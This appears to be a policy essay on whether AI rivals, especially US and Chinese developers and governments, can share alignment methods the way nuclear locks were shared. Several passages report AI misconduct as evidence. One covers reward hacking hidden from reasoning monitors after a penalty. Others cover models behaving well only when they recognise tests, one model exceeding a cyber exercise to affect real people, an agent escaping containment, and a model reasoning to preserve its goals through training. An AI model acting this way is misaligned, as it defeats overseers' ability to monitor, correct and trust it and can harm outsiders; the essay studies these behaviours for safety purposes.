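The giver can also ask for restraint in return. In the bargain that *The IAEA Solution* describes, the leader shares knowledge and the laggard agrees not to race. Money would not work as well as knowledge, because a laggard could take a single payment and start racing again, and a leader paying in instalments would stop once the laggard was too far behind to matter. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. The bargain can hold even if neither side sees everything that happens in the other's laboratories.

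## Is there an alignment method that could be handed over like a lock?

A leader that wants to trade safety knowledge for restraint needs knowledge worth trading. The idea of a coded lock, which American officials described to the Soviet Union, was easy to separate from warhead design, and a recipient could test its own version. One AI developer can hand an alignment method to another in the same way only if the method works and the developers can separate it from whatever makes AI systems more capable.

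### Training from human feedback

The best-known alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is very hard to separate from capability. It owes much to a 2017 paper by safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. In the usual version, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a separate reward model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If the two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points means 95 per cent. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores.

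Training with human feedback pushes a model towards whatever its raters prefer, so it can make the model more useful as well as safer. People who prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison usually also prefer computer code that runs. Earlier language models mainly continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce a list of further questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year the same method helped turn a language model into ChatGPT.

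This is capability spillover, a gain in what an AI system can do that comes from work meant to make it safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., April 2025) uses human feedback as an example. Its developers published the method, so no American official had to decide whether to allow its export. An official who had approved it as a safety measure would also have exported much of what made chatbots commercially useful. Human feedback is probably an extreme case, since people remember it for its large commercial effect. A method for detecting when a model cheats on its tasks may add much less to what the model can do.

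### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues assess whole areas of research, since the spillover from one method says little about the next. They are not entirely independent of the other writers who favour cooperation. Scott Singer, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* for a dialogue on safeguards, is one of them, and so is Robert Trager, who worked on the models of AI races. They list four things that can go wrong when rivals work together:

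- The research may advance the frontier, meaning the most that anyone's AI systems can do. A state that would rather keep such gains to itself has a reason to refuse.
- It may advance the rival in particular, through the results or through the knowledge and computing power that the rival receives along the way.
- It may expose secrets about other technology. To estimate how much damage AI could do in an attack on a country's computer networks, for instance, researchers need to know those networks in depth.
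- It may enable harm, if someone hides a backdoor in shared software or misuses shared computers.

Most of these concerns are familiar from the nuclear cases. American officials feared improving Chinese warheads and revealing secrets, and Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch. The risk of advancing the frontier has no close nuclear counterpart, because nobody expected an American engineer to discover a more powerful bomb while explaining a lock.

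Bucknall and colleagues then consider each risk in four areas where governments or researchers have proposed cooperation:

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Advancing the rival | Exposing secrets | Enabling harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely when it only confirms known facts, though some mathematical methods might reveal new ones | Avoidable if the two sides check only what they have agreed to reveal | Inspectors might learn about chips or a data centre's security | A hidden flaw could let a cheating party pass |
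| Protocols | Very little, since they put existing knowledge in writing | Very little, if both sides already have the knowledge | Very little, if they avoid sensitive subjects | No access to AI systems, but a state may bend standards in its own favour |
| Infrastructure | Tools for safety research can also serve other research, though plenty of tools exist already | Possible, but each side can see what the other does on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Computers can be misused and software can hide backdoors |
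| Evaluation | Little directly, but a hard test can become a target | Ways of getting a model's best performance can improve the rival's model | Serious for tests of cyberattack, slight for tests of bias | Slight for shared questions, greater if testers get access to models |

Verification here means checking a claim that somebody has already made. Discovering what data a model learned from is a hard research problem, but if the developer names a dataset, a verifier only has to confirm or refute it. A verifier might also confirm that a training run used no more computing power than the developer declared, which would not teach anyone how to train a better model. The paper's precedent for this is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The filter in the Joint Verification Experiment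 served much the same purpose.

The equipment is more of a problem than the facts it reports. Building a device that measures how a chip is being used may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and a partner who helps build it could leave a flaw and later use it to hide cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such equipment in the open and paying anyone who finds a flaw.

Protocols are written procedures, such as the rules for incident reports and red lines that Elmgren also wants the two countries to discuss. They carry little risk and offer limited benefit because they record what everyone involved already knows. The main danger is political. Chinese companies and officials have promoted standards that favour them at a United Nations telecommunications agency, then used world trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign firms in China. Bucknall and colleagues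 regard this as an exception.

Infrastructure is harder to share because it has many uses. A computer cluster that scientists buy for safety research can train a cyberattack model just as well.

Evaluation methods are harder to share safely. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers need to see the most it can do, so they look for ways to improve its performance. One early discovery was that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers who share such a technique also share a way to make models more capable. A good test of whether a model can design weapons would also be very useful to someone trying to build such a model, because they could use it to measure their progress.

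On this basis, Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation. They don't advise avoiding the harder two areas, and they find some fairly safe subjects in them. For instance, rivals could compare how well their monitoring systems catch a misbehaving model without testing each other's models.

These are expert judgements about risks that nobody has measured. Bucknall and colleagues reason from simple ideas about rivalry and from examples, without figures for how much capability any joint project has passed on. A reader of the same table could reasonably think that letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre is the most dangerous item in it.

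Training models to behave well is also missing from the table. Verification might confirm that a rival trained its model as promised, and a protocol might specify when the rival should stop, but neither changes what the model tends to do. Similarly, American and Russian engineers could easily share blankets and fences because these stayed outside the warhead.

### From a sentence to a training system

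Knowledge about training varies in how hard it is to pass on, like Ding's simple and complex devices. Some of it fits in a sentence, such as the advice that developers should not penalize a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Google gave an example of why in October 2026.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other programs to search that reasoning for signs of trouble. These programs may find a plan to take a shortcut, such as altering the tests instead of fixing the program, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer may be tempted to penalize the model whenever it writes about shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

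Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small run that was not part of any model Google put into service. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. When Google removed the reasoning from view in a comparable run, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

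If the signs of shortcuts are proportional to their actual number, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The ones the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty worked very well.

One small run and one comparison are weak evidence on their own, especially since Google analysed an existing run rather than planning an experiment. But OpenAI researchers had reported the same effect in 2025, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of Google's system.

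A Chinese developer could follow this advice without learning anything about how Google trains its models, and doing so would barely make its own models more capable. In these respects the advice is as good as the idea of a coded lock, but it does much less. A model whose reasoning nobody penalizes may still take shortcuts, and the developer only has a better chance of noticing them. The developer also has to make sure that its software follows the rule, which Google's accident shows is not automatic.

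The rule may also protect some developers better than others. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points to a benchmark on which Google's models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with a lot of control might conceal a shortcut even if nobody had penalized it for mentioning one. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most control of any model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet.

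Tests and monitoring tools are harder to pass on than a sentence. A laboratory can install another's testing software in a day, but it still has to decide which tests suit its own models and which scores should worry it. Published methods can also leave out details that matter. When METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it explained its methods in an appendix but withheld its code and the instructions it gave the AI models it used.

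Knowledge is hardest to share when it depends on one developer's training system. Suppose a company finds that its agents stop deleting users' files once it adds certain examples to a late stage of training. The effect may depend on the earlier stages, the reward model, and the software that sets the practice tasks. A rival that copies the examples may see no improvement. To find out why, engineers from both companies would have to compare their systems in detail, and those details also make each company's models good.

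In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes the same difficulty among American companies. She writes that competitors need enough detail to repeat a method on their own software and hardware and learn whether it works there. Published papers and safety reports rarely include that much detail. Private exchanges could, but she says they are very difficult socially and legally.

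Some reasons for trusting a model can't be transferred even in principle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. This argument relies partly on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models and partly on how it trained the current ones. A Chinese laboratory could copy every procedure in the report and still lack that experience.

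### How well the methods work

In the same report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

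The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and after reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. A company with that power is more likely to suppress criticism than praise, so the criticism that remains deserves some weight.

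A model that is safe mainly because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe may not stay safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model that would attempt one (10 per cent likely), the ability to succeed (0.1 per cent) and a failure of the safeguards (50 per cent). The risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.005 per cent. If the chance that the model has the ability rises to 10 per cent while its training and safeguards stay the same, the risk becomes 0.5 per cent, a hundred times higher. A PAL, by contrast, works equally well on a large warhead and a small one. If Anthropic gave a rival its training methods and safeguards, it would be sharing the parts of its safety argument that METR's researchers trusted least.

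People inside Anthropic have voiced similar doubts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. How much a rival would gain from today's methods depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks very good if the problem is difficult but within reach of its approach, and that things look grim for everyone if the problem is beyond that reach. A rival could gain a lot from adopting Anthropic's working habits in the first case, but in the second nobody has a working method to share.

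### How alignment differs from a lock

An engineer can test a lock by entering wrong codes and then trying to get round it. Alignment has no such settled test, because a model that behaves well may be doing so only because it has recognised the test. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but the company and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anyone who wanted to pass on the training would first have to find out which explanation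 is right.

A clean test record can be almost worthless if the model can recognise when it is being tested. A badly aligned model that recognised 90 per cent of tests, behaved well in those and misbehaved in half of the rest would fail 5 per cent of tests. Its chance of passing 60 in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. If it recognised 99 per cent of tests, it would fail only 0.5 per cent of them and have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 60. Testers who saw 60 passes might not know which kind of model they had. The recipient of an alignment method would have the same trouble finding out whether it had worked.

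AI models also change much faster than warheads. American locks went through about half a dozen types in 25 years, whereas a leading AI developer may release several models in a single year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers whether Anthropic's models might dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

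A method that suits this year's models may therefore fail on next year's. In the earlier example, help was worth 0.5 units a year to the giver. If the method stops working after six months, the help is worth only 0.25 units in total. The secrets that leak with the method will also go out of date, though probably not all at the same speed.

The rival may also need a different method. A coded switch suits any weapon with an arming circuit, even if engineers have to adapt the details, but AI developers train their models on different data with different software and release them differently. A program that monitors agents on a company's own servers can't monitor downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Monitoring also takes computing power. If it needs one chip for every ten that run the agents, a Chinese company short of chips may decide it can't spare them.

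The closest thing to a lock in AI is probably containment, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Anthropic's report describes several such measures, including confining agents to isolated computers, reviewing the changes they make to code, and running programs that block certain actions. Like a lock in an arming circuit, these measures are meant to keep the system from causing harm. They add little to a model's capabilities, and testers can check them by trying to break out.

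Unlike a warhead, however, a capable AI agent may search for a way around its lock, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Human testers can check only the escape routes they think of, and a more capable model may find others.

### Sharing unfinished methods

Supporters of sharing can reply that developers have most to learn from each other while their methods are unfinished. A rival needs only the idea behind a lock that already works, but until someone has a working alignment method, it helps to know what others have tried and how it failed.

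Suppose only one of ten candidate methods works, and two laboratories can each test one a month. If they work separately and in random order, the first to find it takes 3.85 months on average and the second takes 7.15. If they divide the list and share the results, both have it after three months on average. The slower laboratory gains most, and the world has to worry about its accidents too. By telling each other which methods fail, the two sides would in effect be giving negative guidance, as American engineers did for France, but about safety.

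The calculation assumes that what works in one laboratory works in the other. If it doesn't, a report of failure could persuade a rival to abandon a method it needs. So the laboratories would have to describe how they ran each test as well as the result, which again risks revealing how they train their models.

Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence. She thinks the industry will probably need common safety standards, enforced across countries, but that nobody can write good ones while companies' claims are too vague to check. Publication would let competitors learn from each other. It would also bring in outside scientists, who stand to suffer from a loss of control but gain much less than the companies' employees from moving quickly. Her organisation carries out such investigations and would benefit if companies took her advice, but her colleagues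 who reviewed Anthropic's report give a similar account of how little outsiders can check.

Publishing has the same advantage as McNaughton's public speech about American locks, but a company can't keep what it publishes from a particular rival. Companies will also leave out whatever seems commercially valuable, and according to Cotra, the practical details they omit are often the ones other researchers need.

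Shared methods can also make failures more alike. If two companies use different monitors and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions, each has a good chance of catching an action the other misses when they test each other's agents. If both use the same monitor, they miss the same actions. An unfinished method may also give its recipient too much confidence, as the locks on the Minuteman missiles gave McNamara. The giver can reduce that danger by including a record of the method's failures. Without Google's figures, for example, a laboratory that received a tool for spotting shortcuts in a model's reasoning might well start penalizing whatever the tool found.

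## What AI rivals have shared so far

Rivals learn alignment methods mostly from what developers publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much of their alignment research, and American export rules do not restrict information that anyone can read.

Constitutional AI, a safety method that the American company Anthropic described in December 2022, reached its Chinese rival DeepSeek without any negotiation. The developer writes a list of principles and has a model judge answers by them, which replaces many of the human ratings. Anthropic wanted a cheaper way to make models harmless. Two years later, DeepSeek wrote in the technical report on its V3 model that it had used the same approach for questions whose answers no program could check, using V3's own votes to decide which answers were better. DeepSeek reported notable effects on alignment and much better results in subjective evaluations,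 where a judge decides which answer is preferable. It therefore valued the method at least partly for improving the product.

Published advice can also arrive too late. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek judged helpfulness by the final answer alone, but harmlessness by the whole response, including the reasoning. Two months later OpenAI researchers published their warning against penalizing a model's reasoning. If DeepSeek has changed its training since, that would be good evidence that published alignment research influences what a rival does, but outsiders know only what DeepSeek chooses to describe.

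Chinese companies publish safety tools too. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of small models that anyone can download to screen users' questions and a chatbot's answers. One version checks each answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop the chatbot partway through. Releasing these models is about as close as AI developers have come to sharing a finished safety device, the equivalent of a nuclear weapon lock. But one of the categories Qwen3Guard screens for is "politically sensitive topics", so an American company would want to examine it closely before using it.

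### Chinese tests and what they reveal

Chinese developers have adopted safety procedures as well as methods. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside the leading American companies. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line, beyond which its developer should suspend development or release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published policies based on much the same idea. Concordia has also begun publishing its own tests of Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack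 and biology.

China gained a national counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes in February 2025, a month after Elmgren wrote that it had none. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. In its first months it mainly represented them abroad and did little testing of its own, but it does give foreign institutes a point of contact.

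The companies themselves reveal less. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and carrying out cyberattacks, but had not published the results. The same month DeepSeek published more ordinary safety tests with an article about R1 in *Nature*. DeepSeek reported that R1 was about as safe as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and safer when DeepSeek's external filter was running. These tests mostly measured whether the model gives harmful or biased answers, and they provide little evidence about whether it could escape from a laboratory's computers.

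The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns about the risks of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Two editions from 2025 include Chinese companies:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | F | D |
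| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | not graded | D− |

By December the Chinese companies were roughly level with xAI and Meta, so the gap was not simply between countries. The panel works largely from public documents, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing more without testing more. The disclosure would still help a rival government decide how much to worry.

### Studying a rival's model without asking

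Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test how it behaves, whereas a government that wanted to know how well a Soviet nuclear weapon lock worked had to ask the Soviets or spy on them.

Apollo Research, a laboratory that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. A model that reasons this way may choose an answer to influence how training changes it, rather than because the answer is right. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could equally preserve bad goals.

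Zhipu thus learned about the behaviour for free, and it can look for the same reasoning in its next model. Apollo needed no secrets from Zhipu, and neither had to trust the other. But removing the behaviour takes much more than finding it. Outsiders who have only the finished parameters can't see the data and rewards that produced them, so they can usually tell that something has gone wrong but not which part of the training to change.

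Most of this help goes to China. American companies do not release the parameters of their strongest models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic bar users in China from their services. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to repeat Apollo's work on an American model would have to use one of the weaker open-weight ones. The arrangement also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, which they do for commercial reasons and could stop at any time.

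### Exchanges between American companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results that August. Each company gave the other access through the interface paying customers use, but switched off some of the usual safeguards so the testers could see how the model itself behaved.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused as many as 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, apparently because they were unsure of the answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Both companies learned something they could use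 without having to explain how they trained their models.

The access was still delicate. In early August Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude because it said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. That distinction is hard to enforce, since a tester and a competitor can ask a model the same question. Since even two San Francisco companies quarrelled over access, an American company would find it much harder to grant it to a Chinese company that the US government accuses of distillation.

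Rival AI companies regularly share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum, which then had no Chinese members, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their safeguards, and worrying new abilities. Members don't publish most of what they exchange, so outsiders can't judge how much of it consists of safety techniques.

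Competition law complicates even these exchanges. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a private lawsuit can collect three times their losses. Telling a competitor how to get around a model's safeguards, so that it can fix the same weakness, does not restrain trade, but agreeing with a competitor to release models more slowly might well do so. Other agreements are harder to judge. For example, if five companies agree not to sell any model until it passes a certain test, they may prevent an accident, but they also keep products off the market.

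Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the American government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied, in effect, that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

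Altman seems right about methods and Amodei about pace. The lawsuit concerns slowing down, and nothing in it suggests that sharing a test or a warning is illegal. There is also a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two American competition authorities said that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking the law, and Congress passed a statutory exemption the next year. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators like the 2014 statement. Guidance would probably be enough for technical exchanges. It would do less for a bargain in which a leader shares knowledge and a laggard agrees not to race, because competition law exists to prevent agreements like the laggard's promise.

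### What the governments have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI at a handful of meetings:

| Date | Who met | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no agreement |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi, in Lima | A statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, in New York | The first AI dialogue held within the trade talks |
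| September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, in Washington | An agreement to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | Support for "minimum guardrails", which they did not define |

In these meetings, the two governments have exchanged opinions, principles and promises to talk. The public record does not show either one giving the other a technique for making AI systems safer. The Soviet Union got more from McNaughton's speech, which described a precaution that Soviet engineers could build.

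In Geneva the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions and pressure. No second round of talks followed under Biden. The Lima statement, though short, was an achievement. In it China made a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made and that American officials had publicly urged it to match. But the statement commits the two countries to a principle and leaves each to decide how to carry it out. Neither side learned anything about how the other keeps AI out of its launch procedures.

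The subject then moved to the finance ministries. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). CCTV News, in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, named Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the first AI dialogue, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) placed it within the eighth round of trade talks. Putting AI into the trade talks has an advantage, since those officials meet often and have the attention of both presidents, but they could not discuss how to train a model.

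Just before his summit with Xi, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements by the White House and the Chinese State Council, which are almost identical. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the State Council used "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

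### A channel without rules

Bessent wants a channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The Chinese side seems to have thought about how incident reporting would work. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post about the November dialogue by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people involved in the negotiations. It lists questions the two countries would have to settle: which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which events a country must report, how soon and with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. It argues that a channel based on a verbal promise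 is not enough, and that without reports nobody can build the record of cases needed to understand how the risks are changing.

The details determine how much anyone should believe an alert. Suppose American investigators trace an intrusion to Chinese computers, and at first think an escaped AI agent and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that China would report 80 per cent of real accidents and pass off 40 per cent of attacks as accidents. A report would then raise the chance of an accident from 50 to 67 per cent (0.8/(0.8 + 0.4)), which is unlikely to reassure the investigators. If a report had to include evidence that China could fake in only 5 per cent of attacks, the chance would rise to 94 per cent (0.8/(0.8 + 0.05)).

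The stricter rule has a drawback, because it also makes silence more informative. If no report comes, the chance of an accident falls to 25 per cent under the loose rule (0.2/(0.2 + 0.6)) and 17 per cent under the strict one (0.2/(0.2 + 0.95)). But the developer may be silent because it hasn't noticed that its agent has escaped. A channel therefore works much better if developers monitor their agents well, and if either government can use it to ask questions as well as to confess.

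### Did the November round take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include, besides the incident channel, an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. This would bring the governments closer to sharing technical methods than anything they had done before, though how close would depend on what "best practices" covers. Officials could compare when companies run tests and who sees the results without revealing much. Exchanging the tests themselves would be riskier, because a good test of a dangerous ability helps a developer build that ability.

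Neither government appears to have announced that the November round was held. In a Caixin article of 24 November on what the dialogue should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round as due that month. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted that meeting as the round. If specialists met separately at the end of the month, nothing they decided has become public.

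Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more definite, describing an agreement that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

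The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention an agreement on military operations. If Bessent is right, the two countries have extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to other forces. Since they haven't published a text, it is hard to know what either would consider a violation.

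Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but noted that it is used only after something has gone wrong. He thought the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, and that an idea that had become American policy stood in the way. The governments are far apart on such rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

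### Why China suspects the talks

Chinese officials have long suspected that American concern about AI safety is partly a way to hold China back. In October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

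The timing of American actions in 2026 did not help. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The day after the meeting, Bessent, who leads the safety dialogue, called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the best defence against them was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Chinese officials could reasonably notice that he wants China to stay behind while he leads talks with them on safety.

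A Chinese official also has more specific worries. A promise by both countries not to release models above a certain level of ability until they have proved them safe could favor the Americans, even if it looks fair. If only American companies are near that level, they would already have experience and customers when the rule began to bind China. Incident reports are another worry, because a company explaining how an agent escaped has to describe what the agent could do, which could show a rival how advanced the company is.

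These suspicions resemble Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch in American locks. Pakistani engineers, however, could turn down those locks and build their own. China can write its own safety rules and is doing so, but it cannot create a channel to Washington by itself, because an arrangement between two countries is useful only if both believe in it.

China has agreed to talk despite its suspicion. It accepted the incident channel even though chip controls were outside the discussion, and the people Yuyuan Tantian interviewed wanted firmer reporting duties than any the Americans have publicly described. In the same post, Yuyuan Tantian insists that China must take a full part in the discussion and that other countries should be heard, which suggests that Beijing most dislikes being handed rules that Americans have already written. At the moment, China's government sounds more willing than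 Trump's to accept binding rules. It may be sincere, or it may find it easy to support rules that it expects Washington to refuse.

### Engineers who already know each other

The nuclear laboratories built their trust by doing technical work together, beginning with the Joint Verification Experiment. The AI dialogue has so far brought together officials who work mainly on trade. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". The Associated Press quoted him in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), carried by ABC News. Whether the effort works for AI depends a good deal on who answers the incident channel. Engineers who deal with the same few people each time may learn whose explanations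 to believe, while diplomats who pass on sealed messages will learn much less.

Many American and Chinese AI researchers studied together, whereas American and Soviet warhead designers had hardly met before 1988. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had work accepted by one of the field's main conferences in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. American and Chinese researchers also use the same software, read the same papers and have often had the same supervisors. According to Ding's theory, ties this strong should let them pass on even complex methods if their governments and employers wanted them to.

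Those ties are personal, though, and people can easily grow afraid to use them. The November 2026 scandal over Jensen Huang, the longtime head of the chipmaker Nvidia, began with a report that he had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think that anyone had compromised secrets. Still, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the scandal among the frictions surrounding the summit. A Chinese-born engineer at an American laboratory who remembers Wen Ho Lee might well not reply to an old classmate's question about monitoring.

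Unofficial meetings carry less risk. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West, among them Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences at which Americans talked about nuclear weapon locks. Participants get to know each other and issue statements, but don't build anything together.

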